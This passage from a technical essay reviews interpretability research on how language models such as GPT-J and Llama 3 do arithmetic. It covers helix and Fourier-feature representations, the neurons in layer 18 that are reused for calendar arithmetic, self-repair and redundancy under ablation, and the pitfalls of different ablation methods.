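where $B(a)$ lists the number itself and its coordinates on each circle, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's states by linear regression. A line plus one circle makes a spiral, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a helix. With periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 it has nine terms. The choice of periods took some judgement: the peak at 2 vanished when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, and they picked 100 partly because people count in base 10.

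To check that the model uses this structure, they patched the fit instead of the real state. Take 31 + 8 as the original prompt and 6 + 8 as the donor. They replaced the state at "31" with the value that the fitted helix gives for 6, and measured how far the logit of 14 rose. On average, at the best layer for each method, the rise was:

| What they patched in | Rise in the donor answer's logit |
|---|---|
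| The donor's real state | 8.34 |
| Helix, nine terms | 7.21 |
| Circles only, without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components of the real state | 6.13 |
| Polynomial, nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix did better than the principal components, which are a strong general-purpose summary because they are the directions in which the states vary most. It also worked for numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had left out of the fit, while a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. The results were weaker outside addition and subtraction, where the helix did worse than the principal components for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x - a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that numbers may have structure the helix misses.

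To study the sum, they looked at the last position, because attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the operands there. At some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b did better in the patching test at this position than 27 principal components. They also took the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effects, about 1% of the total, and described each neuron's input by a formula with linear and periodic terms in a, b and a + b. When they replaced the real inputs with the formulas' values and mean-ablated all other neurons, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance that the real values gave.

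They suspect that GPT-J adds the angles using trigonometric identities like the ones above, but they could not isolate that computation. This is a serious gap, because finding 14 on a helix at "=" shows only that the model represents the answer in its usual format for numbers. A lookup table that mapped 6 and 8 to the model's usual code for 14 would produce the same helix. Small networks trained on modular addition can also use a different procedure with circular representations, called the "Pizza", so finding circles for the inputs and the answer doesn't establish how the model computes the answer.

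The evidence is also weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, which got 98% of the sums right. In this model, the helix for a + b had less effect on the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

GPT-J's mistakes fit well with the idea that it represents numbers on circles. When it gives a wrong number, that number is 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Sums that need a carry were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low, which is evidence against forgotten carries as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the conversion of the helix into logits, where a period of 10 dominates and numbers 10 away from the answer also score highly. But a bag of heuristics would make the same mistakes if its last-digit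 rules were stronger than its range rules.

### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues supplied some of the missing evidence by asking Llama 3.1 8B about months, weekdays and hours. They found that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six steps around the circle of 12 on which it represents the months.

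The model's accuracy hints at this. It is right every time when the month's number and the offset add up to 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when they add up to more. On a circle of months, the step from December to January would be no harder than any other. Probes also did not find the circle at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had begun to form its answer.

The model combines the two inputs in the MLP of layer 18, as the DAS results indicated. When Feucht and colleagues swapped either the starting point or the offset just before this MLP in the three calendar and clock tasks, the answer changed as predicted in 93% to 99% of test pairs. Swapping the output just after the MLP worked in 85% to 98% of pairs. In plain addition, the output swap worked 97% of the time, but the operand swaps worked only 62% and 64%.

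They then patched the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". At layer 18, patches between tasks gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks. For months, they did so about as often as the unpatched model answers correctly. Patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. This worked in over 60% of cases if answers that were 100 too high, such as 114, count as successes. Circles with periods up to 100 would produce this error, because 14 and 114 have the same position on all of the circles that Feucht and colleagues found. The patches also distinguished 3 from 15, although both stand for March.

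The model often computes the correct sum even when it names the wrong month. For example, it answers incorrectly when asked which month is twenty months after October, but patching its state into an addition prompt can reveal the correct sum, 30. The model had added correctly but failed to convert 30 to June. Across the month questions it answered incorrectly, patching revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

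Patching between tasks is better evidence than transferring an answer between two formats of the same problem. The donor "6+8=" never had "February" as its answer, so the patch can't simply have delivered a finished output. The state at layer 18 must hold something that works as a number in both settings. (The general caution about DAS still applies to these swaps.)

The results for weekdays are messier. To predict the results of patching, Feucht and colleagues had to assume that the model counts Monday as 5, a number they found by looking at the results. In a later experiment, counting Saturday as 0, and therefore Monday as 2, worked best. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

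### Turning the dials

The patches show that layer 18 holds a number but not what form it takes. To find out, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition to read the sine and cosine of the sum's angle for every period up to 150. The probes reliably recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same periods appeared when the researchers applied these probes to the questions about months, weekdays and hours, and none of them matches the length of those cycles (12, 7 and 24).

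They then used the probes to steer the model. "Four months after March" has the sum 7, so setting the circles to the angles for 6 should give June instead of July. For a period $T$ and a target number $n'$, the new coordinates are

$$\left(\alpha\, r_T \cos\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \ \alpha\, r_T \sin\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T}\right)$$

where $r_T$ is the point's original distance from the centre of the circle and $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering. Averaged over prompts, this moved the answers to the chosen targets in all four tasks. Because the probes had seen only addition, their effect on months is good evidence that the model uses these directions for both.

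However, Feucht and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, which puts each point ten times as far from the centre as the original. They caution that needing such a high value suggests the Fourier features at layer 18 may not fully override later computation. If these circles held everything that later layers use, turning them at their normal size should have been enough. Results for single prompts were also noisier than the averages. For example, "Seven months after January" could be steered to most months, but steering largely failed for "Three months after January".

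### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

To find out which neurons write the sum, Feucht and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector with the DAS subspace for the answer. In 28 of the roughly 14,000 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, a large part of the output vector lay in the subspace for addition. They set the cut-off by eye. Nearly all the neurons they found the same way for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

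They tested the set by zeroing it, by keeping it and zeroing the rest of that MLP, and by flipping the sign of its activations. The accuracies, with offsets limited to one cycle, were:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in this MLP | The 28 zeroed | The 28 flipped | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, operands 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
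| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

For offsets of 13 to 24 months, keeping only the 28 neurons raised accuracy from 65% to 71%. But the set is sufficient only within this MLP. Most of the new errors involved two large operands, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods.

The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period. A neuron that fires every 10 steps as the sum grows also writes to the circle of period 10, and the same pattern holds for the other periods. Two neurons handle parity. Zeroing just these two at the last position shifted probability from the right answer to the numbers on either side of it, which have the wrong parity.

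The design of Llama's MLPs suggests how these neurons might do the multiplication that the Clock requires. Each neuron reads the residual stream twice, through a "gate" and an "up" vector. It applies a nonlinear function to the gate reading, then multiplies the result by the up reading to get its activation. In questions about hours, the gate of neuron 8887 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up vector responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5. Their product is large for a question about six hours after 15:00, where the sum, 21, leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5.

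The activations of the six neurons of period 5 vary in size and can be negative, and each scales an arrow on the circle of period 5. If the neurons were all on-off switches like this, each for one pair of remainders, they would cover only six of the 25 possible pairs. Feucht and colleagues added up the arrows for various questions about hours and found that the total pointed roughly to the right remainder. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 each point to the position of 22 on their own circle.

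This is the closest anyone in this debate has come to showing the addition step, but it doesn't yet establish that the model uses the Clock for plain sums. In the questions about hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one input through the gate vector and the other through the up vector. In plain addition, none of them does, and both vectors respond to both operands. Feucht and colleagues link this to the poor results of their operand swaps, which suggest that the model has already partly merged the operands before layer 18. They propose that reading the inputs separately helps the model to multiply, but they don't derive the activations from the trigonometric identities.

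### One neuron, two descriptions

A neuron that fires when the result is 4 modulo 10 can fit two descriptions at once. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic neuron with the label "the result leaves remainder 4 when divided by 10". Feucht and colleagues would place it in the group of neurons with period 10 and say that its output vector points to 144°.

The labelling algorithm that Nikankin and colleagues used can't distinguish a neuron that follows a rule for a particular digit from one whose activation follows a smooth wave. If the wave peaked at results ending in 4 and fell to zero at results ending in 9, the neuron would still have about 90% of its peak activation on results ending in 3 or 5, which doesn't look much like a rule for 4. But the algorithm would give it a perfect match for that rule, because it only checks whether the problems with the highest scores fit the label,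 and here they all do.

Many findings therefore don't distinguish between the two accounts. Both predict that removing the neurons for a pattern will reduce accuracy on problems that fit the pattern, that changing the last-digit neurons will change the last digit of the answer, and that a model without its parity neurons will confuse 14 with 13 and 15.

Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku can also be read as evidence for either a structured procedure or a set of heuristics. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced two parallel paths in the model's additions, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. They used the method of *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces a model's MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one unit of that component responds to operands ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers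 ending in 5. For 36 + 59, such a unit leaves 85, 95 and 105 among the nearby candidates, and the rough-size path has to choose between them. The reviewer calls this a set of learned heuristics and lookup tables, but it is also a structured division of labour, in which the last-digit path uses a short period and the rough-size path a long one.

Some labels are harder to match to periodic units. Neuron 2919 in layer 31, which fires for sums with a 6 in the tens place, could be a unit of period 100. But neuron 1647 in layer 29 fires for results divisible by 8, and no group of Feucht and colleagues has that period. Neuron 12439, which fires for results between 150 and 180, can't be purely a unit of period 100, because such a unit would respond equally around 65, 165 and 265. A count of the subtractions with operands up to 300 shows that at most a third of the problems that activate such a unit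 most strongly would have results between 150 and 180, and the label requires 60%. However, neurons 1647 and 12439 were both identified on subtraction, and they are in later layers than the one Feucht and colleagues studied.

This supports the reply from Nikankin and colleagues, who argue for heuristics and call Fourier features "only a partial view" because many other features, and heuristics that rely on them, also contribute to the answers. They were responding to earlier work on a model fine-tuned for addition, and the later results in ordinary pretrained models answer part of their objection. But the helix's poor results in multiplication and division and the high steering strength both suggest that they are right that the mechanism involves more than Fourier features. Their reply also narrows the dispute, since heuristics that rely on Fourier features could be the later stages of a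 procedure that starts with those features.

Three disagreements remain. One is whether the parts are coordinated, which they aren't in a bag of heuristics. Contributions add up in both accounts, because adding arrows on a circle is also a kind of voting. The accounts differ on whether the neurons in a group are tuned to one another, so that their total points to the correct angle even for operands that no single neuron singles out. The plots for period 5 suggest that they are, but only roughly and mainly for questions about hours. There is better evidence of order between stages, because the model has to form the sum 14 before it can turn it into February.

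It is also unclear whether one rule covers all operands. The best argument that it does is the reuse of the same 28 neurons for months, hours and plain sums. But these neurons do worse with large operands, and GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, where the tests of the helix stop. The evidence also points to more than one algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists the Clock, which has no carry step, alongside studies that found attention heads for carrying, and separate steps for column sums and carries, in models with seven billion parameters.

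The last disagreement is about how the model forms the sum before the result-labelled neurons fire. The results from layer 18 partly support the heuristic account. The 28 neurons fire according to the sum, so many of them would probably get result labels, but they take input directly from the operands. At least some result-labelled neurons must therefore help compute the sum, whereas the column-subtraction objection supposed that they only translate it. In GPT-J, by contrast, most of the late neurons seem to take as input a sum that earlier layers have already computed.

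We have no strong reason to expect every model to learn the same method. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained on addition from scratch develop circular representations when the answer spans several tokens, because each token then requires a sum modulo 1,000. When the answer is a single token, as in nearly all the experiments on Llama 3, several strategies work, and the representation a model learns depends on the optimiser.

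## Why removing an important part may change nothing

When Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons labeled with a heuristic, Llama 3 8B still solved about two thirds of the problems that fit the heuristic. The neurons may have contributed to those answers too, because a part can contribute to every answer without its removal changing any of them. This can happen for either of two reasons. In *passive redundancy*, several parts contribute to the same answer at once, so the others are enough when one is removed. In *self-repair*, later parts change what they do after an ablation and make up part of the loss. Each undermines a different conclusion, as two small examples show.

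### Ten circuits for one answer

Suppose that five groups of neurons each add 1 to the logit of 158, the right answer to 226 - 68, giving it a logit of 5 in the intact model. Suppose also that the logit of 168, the highest-scoring wrong answer, stays at 2.5 no matter which groups are removed. Removing any one group lowers the logit of 158 to 4, and removing any two lowers it to 3, so the model still answers 158. Removing any three lowers it to 2, and the model answers 168.

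Removing the groups one at a time and counting right answers will wrongly suggest that none of them matters. This mistake is easy to correct by measuring the logit of 158, which drops by exactly 1 each time.

The keep-only test can't single out one set of groups, and measuring logits doesn't fix this. Any three of the five groups are enough for the right answer, so all ten possible trios pass. Each trio also passes the knockout test, because removing it leaves only two groups. Two researchers could correctly report that two different trios, with only one group in common, are each necessary and sufficient, although the intact model uses all five groups.

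Naganna and colleagues claim that their shared neurons are both necessary and sufficient for arithmetic within the late MLPs. Their random-neuron control can't show that the set is unique, because a random sample would fail both tests even if many other sets of three neurons would pass. To test uniqueness, you would have to search for a second set that works and overlaps with the first as little as possible.

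### A part that works only when another is gone

Suppose that part A raises the logit of the answer 158 by 3, and that part B, in a later layer, does the same only when A is missing. Removing either part alone leaves the logit at 3. Removing both leaves it at 0, and the model answers 168.

This time the logits are no help, because each single knockout costs exactly nothing. The keep-only test goes wrong too. Keeping only B means ablating A, which makes B active, so B passes the test even though it contributes nothing on ordinary inputs. (That makes B a hidden pathway.)

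Because of passive redundancy, a set of parts may be enough to do the task without being the set the model uses. Self-repair means that a part may contribute to the answer even when removing it doesn't hurt performance.

The *interaction term* helps to tell the two apart. If $E(A)$ is the drop in the right answer's logit when A is ablated, and $E(A,B)$ the drop when both are, then

$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

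Since $E(A,B) - E(A)$ is the cost of removing B once A has already gone, $I$ measures how much more B matters without A. Here are the values for the two examples and for two other arrangements:

| How A and B are related | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1 logit independently (two of the five groups) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A adds 3 logits, and B adds 3 only if A is gone | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
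| A adds 1 logit, and B subtracts 0.7 in response | 0.3 | -0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B turns A's output into 3 logits | 3 | 3 | 3 | -3 |

All of this assumes that we measure logits. If we count right answers, removing one or two of the five groups has no effect, but removing three makes the model fail. The joint effect is larger than the sum of the single effects, as with a real backup, even though no group has changed what it does.

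### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first well-known case of self-repair comes from a task about names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model, chooses the final name in a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody. The right answer is "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy "Mary" to the output. When they mean-ablated the name movers, other heads that don't normally copy the name in this task began to do so. The researchers called these heads backup name movers.

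In the same study, removing any one MLP after the first layer left performance good, but removing all of them at once made the model unable to do the task. Either kind of redundancy could explain this result.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a larger model, with seven billion parameters, that was completing facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance:

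- The *direct effect* is what the layer itself writes towards the answer's logit. The logit lens gives this without any ablation.
- The *total effect* is the change in the logit when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets all later layers recompute.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising because an ablation also removes whatever later layers needed from the ablated one. In one example, after they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, the attention heads of layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

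In these examples, the ablation also changed the effect of late MLPs. In the intact model, these MLPs pushed the answer's logit down when an attention layer had pushed it up. After the ablation, they pushed it down less. This made up for the lost contribution without any backup component taking over (third row of the table).

This model was trained without dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training and so can lead a model to develop backups. Dropout therefore cannot explain why the model copes with missing parts.

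### How normalisation imitates repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers or chosen tasks. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of the model's training data. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a head's direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3.

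Repair, in which later parts of a model make up for the loss of an ablated head, has been found in models of several families and sizes, mainly in later layers, but it was partial and noisy. For the same head, later parts made up for almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where ablating the head improved the prediction.

More surprisingly, even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed repair. In this model, no attention head or MLP comes after them. All that remains is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length, before the model computes the logits. A head that strongly predicts the right token tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything left in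 the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer, the new logit is

$$\ell' = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\ell + \Delta\mathrm{DE}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the old logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. It has dropped by only 0.21, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss.

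The size of this effect depends on the kind of ablation. Ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M shrank the scale on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. These percentages are for the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

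Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure only as a rough guide. In their introduction they describe it as 30% of the *repair*, which is a different quantity. For example, if the direct effect is 0.5 and the total repair is 0.3, then 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the repair.

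For arithmetic, the important point is that the final normalisation can't rescue an answer. It multiplies the logits of all tokens by the same factor, so if an ablation has put 168 above 158, rescaling leaves it there. It can't explain why Llama 3 8B still gets two thirds of the problems right. It also cancels out of the faithfulness score that Nikankin and colleagues use, because they divide the right answer's logit by the largest one. (Each layer also normalises its own input, and a change there could alter what later parts compute.)

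### Backup or counterweight?

Rushing and Nanda traced repair to normalisation and also to small numbers of MLP neurons that had counteracted the ablated head and did so less once it was removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

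How to interpret A's small total effect depends on whether B is a backup or a counterweight. If B is a backup, the total effect understates what A does in the intact model. If B is a counterweight that cancels 0.7 of A's 1 logit, the total effect of 0.3 is a fair measure of what the model gains from A, and the direct effect overstates it. Removing both A and B also reduces the logit by 0.3, so ablating them together reveals no larger loss.

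*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that counterweights cause self-repair in general. The researchers asked four models whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the activation of these neurons in steps instead of deleting them. The steps went from the normal value, through a neutral midpoint, to the value on the opposite statement, and at each step the researchers measured what later parts of the model contributed.

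A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should do nothing until some threshold and then jump, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. Of 81 later parts, 68 changed reliably with the signal, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to it. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the steps in between fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 in the four models. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, neuron 8972 in layer 23 slightly opposed the right verdict in the intact model (-0.10 logits) but supported it (+0.25) once the main neuron pushed hard enough against it.

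This is good evidence that the response is gradual, at least for true-or-false verdicts, but weaker evidence that the parts are counterweights in the ordinary sense. Ahmad and colleagues call a part a counterweight if its contribution rises as the signal falls, and a backup that took over gradually would also meet that definition. They also found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect they checked, well below the 30% mentioned above. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because changing a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

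Cancellation also seems common without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about -0.2 (-1 means exactly opposite, 0 means unrelated). When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed in response. This can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2, the model with the backup name movers, doesn't show the pattern.

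For Llama, though, it gives a reason to expect that ablating neurons in one layer will change the next layer. Numbers were among the tokens with the most corrections in Llama 3.1 8B. But Patrawala and colleagues counted these corrections in long written answers about science, history and similar topics, not in sums. The arithmetic knockouts also act on the state at "=", not at the numbers.

### Searching for what was hidden

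A perfect backup does nothing in the intact model, so any score computed for one part at a time in that model will be the same for the backup as for an irrelevant part. Conditional co-ablation, a method from 2026, avoids this problem by removing the known parts first. It then ranks every other part by how much more its ablation lowers performance than it did in the intact model. For a single pair of parts, this difference is the interaction term.

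On the name task in GPT-2 small, conditional co-ablation ranked a random known backup head above a random other head 94.1% of the time (a ROC-AUC of 0.941), compared with 81.5% for the best score based on the intact model and 50% for guessing. After the name movers were removed, the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads were already contributing a little to the right answer in the intact model.

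The method performed much worse on a broader test. Its ranking agreed with a separate measurement of repair in eleven of twelve cases, which covered four kinds of mechanism, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The experimenter must also supply the set of parts to remove first.

A different search found no strong backup circuit. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models choose between living and non-living continuations, such as "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the" and "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the". They found a circuit in each model, and removing its 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1. They repeated the circuit search after deleting these connections, and again after deleting the whole circuit.

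That is evidence against a ready-made substitute, but it doesn't show that the circuit is unique. In the example with five groups, a researcher who deleted one trio and searched again would also find nothing, because the remaining two groups can't produce the answer. Yet nine other trios would have passed the original tests. Punzo and colleagues warn against reading their circuits as complete or unique.

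### What the surviving two thirds could mean

These measurements of self-repair concern names, facts, ordinary text, true-or-false verdicts and living things, not arithmetic. Two searches of the preprint literature found no study that measures self-repair in an arithmetic circuit, though a wider search might find one. There is some evidence of redundancy in the arithmetic circuit from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, where removing either of two late heads with a clear answer signal left accuracy at 100%. But we can't tell from an accuracy score which kind of redundancy this is.

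The same applies to the average drop of 29 percentage points in accuracy when Llama 3 8B loses all the neurons for one heuristic. If the redundancy is passive, these neurons may have contributed to every problem on which they fire, and the 29 points reflect how many of those problems had too little support from other neurons to be answered correctly without them. In the five-group example, the model can lose one group and still solve a problem that matches all five, but not one that matches only three. The size of the drop would then depend on the mix of problems as well as on the heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues also use passive redundancy to explain, in part, why some answers stay correct.

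If self-repair occurred, the ablated neurons contributed more than the 29 points, and other neurons changed their activations to compensate. The labelled neurons are spread over layers 16 to 31, so 15 later layers could compensate for a loss in layer 16.

The difference matters for the dispute over whether models do arithmetic with an algorithm or a bag of heuristics. A bag of heuristics needs only passive redundancy, in which each rule contributes to the answer regardless of what the others do. The heuristic account doesn't predict neurons that coordinate by responding to what is still missing from the answer. But finding such neurons wouldn't be good evidence for an arithmetic algorithm, because Llama's layers seem to correct one another on nearly all text.

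Two changes to the original experiment would help to separate the explanations:

- Zero the neurons for one heuristic, but hold all the other late neurons at the values they had in the intact run. If accuracy falls well below two thirds, the other neurons had been making up for the loss.
- Zero only those neurons for the heuristic that are in layer 31, the last layer. Nothing comes after them except the final normalisation, which can't rescue an answer. Any answers that survive must be due to passive redundancy, or to neurons that didn't matter.

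Self-repair could also affect which neurons get a label. Nikankin and colleagues chose their top 200 neurons per layer by patching one neuron at a time, which measures total effects. If later layers repair the loss of a neuron, that neuron would rank too low, and so would a backup that is inactive in the intact model. The high faithfulness of the selected neurons doesn't rule this out, because a set of neurons can be enough without including every neuron the model uses.

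Rushing and Nanda argue that even a large underestimate of importance will rarely hide the most important parts, because repair is usually partial and a few parts matter far more than the rest. Parts near the cut-off are the most likely to be misclassified, and with 3,200 neurons in each arithmetic circuit, there could be many of them.

### Joint knockouts and their number

Nikankin and colleagues' prompt-by-prompt knockout was already joint, since it removed neurons for many of a problem's heuristics together. But because they counted right answers, their result doesn't distinguish passive redundancy from self-repair, as we would expect accuracy to collapse under either.

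Joint knockouts that measure logits would be more informative. If the heuristics contribute to the logits independently, the losses should add up, with interaction terms close to zero. Positive terms would suggest backups or counterweights. Negative terms would mean that one part provides input to another, as in the last row of the table, and a procedure with steps in a fixed order should produce many of these. However, some negative terms would also be consistent with the heuristic account, since Nikankin and colleagues suppose that their "indirect" heuristics supply features to later layers.

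There are too many combinations of neurons to test them all. A circuit of 3,200 neurons has about 5.1 million pairs and 5.5 billion trios, and the number of possible subsets has 964 digits. Each combination needs a run on every test problem, so testing just the pairs on 100 problems would take over 500 million runs. Testing whole heuristics instead of neurons makes small combinations manageable, because a hundred heuristics have only 4,950 pairs and 161,700 trios.

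Removing parts in small combinations may not be enough to show that they matter. Suppose B takes over when A is removed, and C takes over only when both are gone. Removing any one or two of the three then changes nothing, not even the logits. An experimenter who tested every pair would find no interaction and might reasonably conclude that none of the three parts matters.

A check that uses less compute is to compare the loss from ablating a whole set of neurons at once with the sum of the losses from ablating each one alone. For 50 neurons, this takes only 51 ablated runs per problem. A large gap would show that the neurons don't act independently, but not which ones interact. A small gap would be harder to interpret, because positive and negative interactions can cancel out.

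## When an intervention creates a state the model never enters

An ablation can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no prompt would produce. Number circles illustrate this. On the circle of period 10, where neighbouring digits are 36° apart, 0 sits at (1, 0), 1 at (0.809, 0.588) and 2 at (0.309, 0.951). Every digit is at distance 1 from the centre.

Mean ablation replaces the current digit with the average of all ten. Because the digits are evenly spaced, that average is the centre, (0, 0), which does not represent any digit.

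If you patch only one of the two coordinates, copying the first from digit 0 into digit 2, the point moves to (1, 0.951). It is then 1.38 from the centre, at an angle of 43.6°, which is closer to the angle for digit 1 than to the angle for 0 or 2.

Both points are *off-distribution states*, internal states that no ordinary input produces. Of the 90 ways to copy the first coordinate from one digit to another, 64 give a point that doesn't represent any digit. The other 26 can also mislead. For example, copying the first coordinate of 2 into 7 gives (0.309, -0.951), which is the point for 8.

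### Is the centre of the circle neutral?

Whether the circle's centre amounts to "no information" depends on what later layers compute from it. Suppose they score each digit by multiplying the point's coordinates by that digit's coordinates and adding the products. When the point is at the position for 2, the digit 2 scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.81. When the point is at the centre, all ten digits score 0, so none has an advantage, as the experimenter intended.

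Now suppose that a later layer has ten neurons, one per digit, and that each fires only when its digit's score exceeds 0.9. On an ordinary input exactly one of them fires, with a strength of 0.1. At the centre none fires. Suppose a further neuron promotes 7 whenever none of the neurons for the other nine digits fires. It would be right on every ordinary input, but it would also promote 7 at the centre, so the ablated model would favour answers ending in 7. At the patched point (1, 0.951), the neurons for 0, 1 and 2 all fire, with strengths of 0.10, 0.47 and 0.31.

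Moving the activation at "=" to the centre of the circle creates a state that no prompt produces, because the rest of the residual stream still marks the prompt as a subtraction that needs an answer, while no number is represented on the circle. The centre alone may be close to what later layers normally receive, since most text contains no sums and those layers must handle residual streams with no number on the circle.

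GPT-J represents numbers on circles, but it also represents their size along a line, and the average of points on a line is another point on the line. Over the 45,451 subtractions with operands from 0 to 300, the average result is exactly 100. Mean ablation of a part that carried the whole result would therefore erase the last digit but set the size to 100. This would probably do less damage on problems with answers near 100 than on 226 - 68, which equals 158, even if the part did the same work for all of them.

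### Choosing the replacement value

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage from ablation. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the part carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm the replacement value does by making the model treat the input as a different one, or process it in a way it never processed any training input. Deletion shows what the part contributes, but an ablation measures the two together.

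The optimal constant minimises spoofing. It starts at the mean, and an optimiser adjusts it until the ablated model's predictions over the whole task are as close as possible to the full model's. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. Resample ablation, for instance, is equivalent to trying constants at random and averaging the damage, and that average can't be lower than the damage from the optimal constant. Any extra damage from another such replacement must therefore come from spoofing.

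Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the name task. For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. It did 89% as much damage as using values from a matched prompt, the same sentence with other names. These experiments did not test arithmetic, and single neurons may behave differently from whole heads, but the results suggest that most of the damage from the usual ablations may not come from lost information.

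Each replacement makes its own assumption and risks its own error in arithmetic:

| Replacement | Assumption | Place on the period-10 circle | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | An activation of 0 means "off" | The origin, which may not be the centre | A part that supplies a constant background looks as if it did arithmetic |
| Mean | An average of numbers is no number | The centre | Parts look too important if later layers have thresholds, and answers of average size survive too well |
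| Resample | Only the loss of the right value does harm, not the arrival of a wrong one | Another digit | Parts look too important because the new value conflicts with the rest |
| Optimal | The best constant adds nothing of its own | Wherever the loss is lowest | Parts look dispensable because the constant makes up for them |

The problem with zero ablation is easiest to see on a circle that isn't centred on the origin. If the circle has centre (3, 0) and radius 1, setting both coordinates to zero puts the point three units to the left of the centre. This is the direction of the digit 5, at three times the usual distance, so every problem now looks like one whose final digit is 5.

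Resampling always sets a circle to a position that matches a real digit, but it leaves the other circles unchanged. Suppose the resampled part carries only the circle of period 10, and the donor prompt is "41 + 6 =". Resampling from this donor in "226 - 68 =" moves the circle of period 10 to 7, but the circle of period 2 still marks the answer as even, and no even number ends in 7.

The optimal constant carries the opposite risk. In a keep-only test, the experimenter would tune a constant for each of the thousands of excluded neurons, and these constants could help the remaining circuit in a way that the excluded neurons never did. They would also suit common answers better than rare ones. In the range, 301 subtractions have the result 0 and only 143 have the result 158, so constants tuned on all the subtractions would tend to favour small answers.

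### Choosing the prompts for an average

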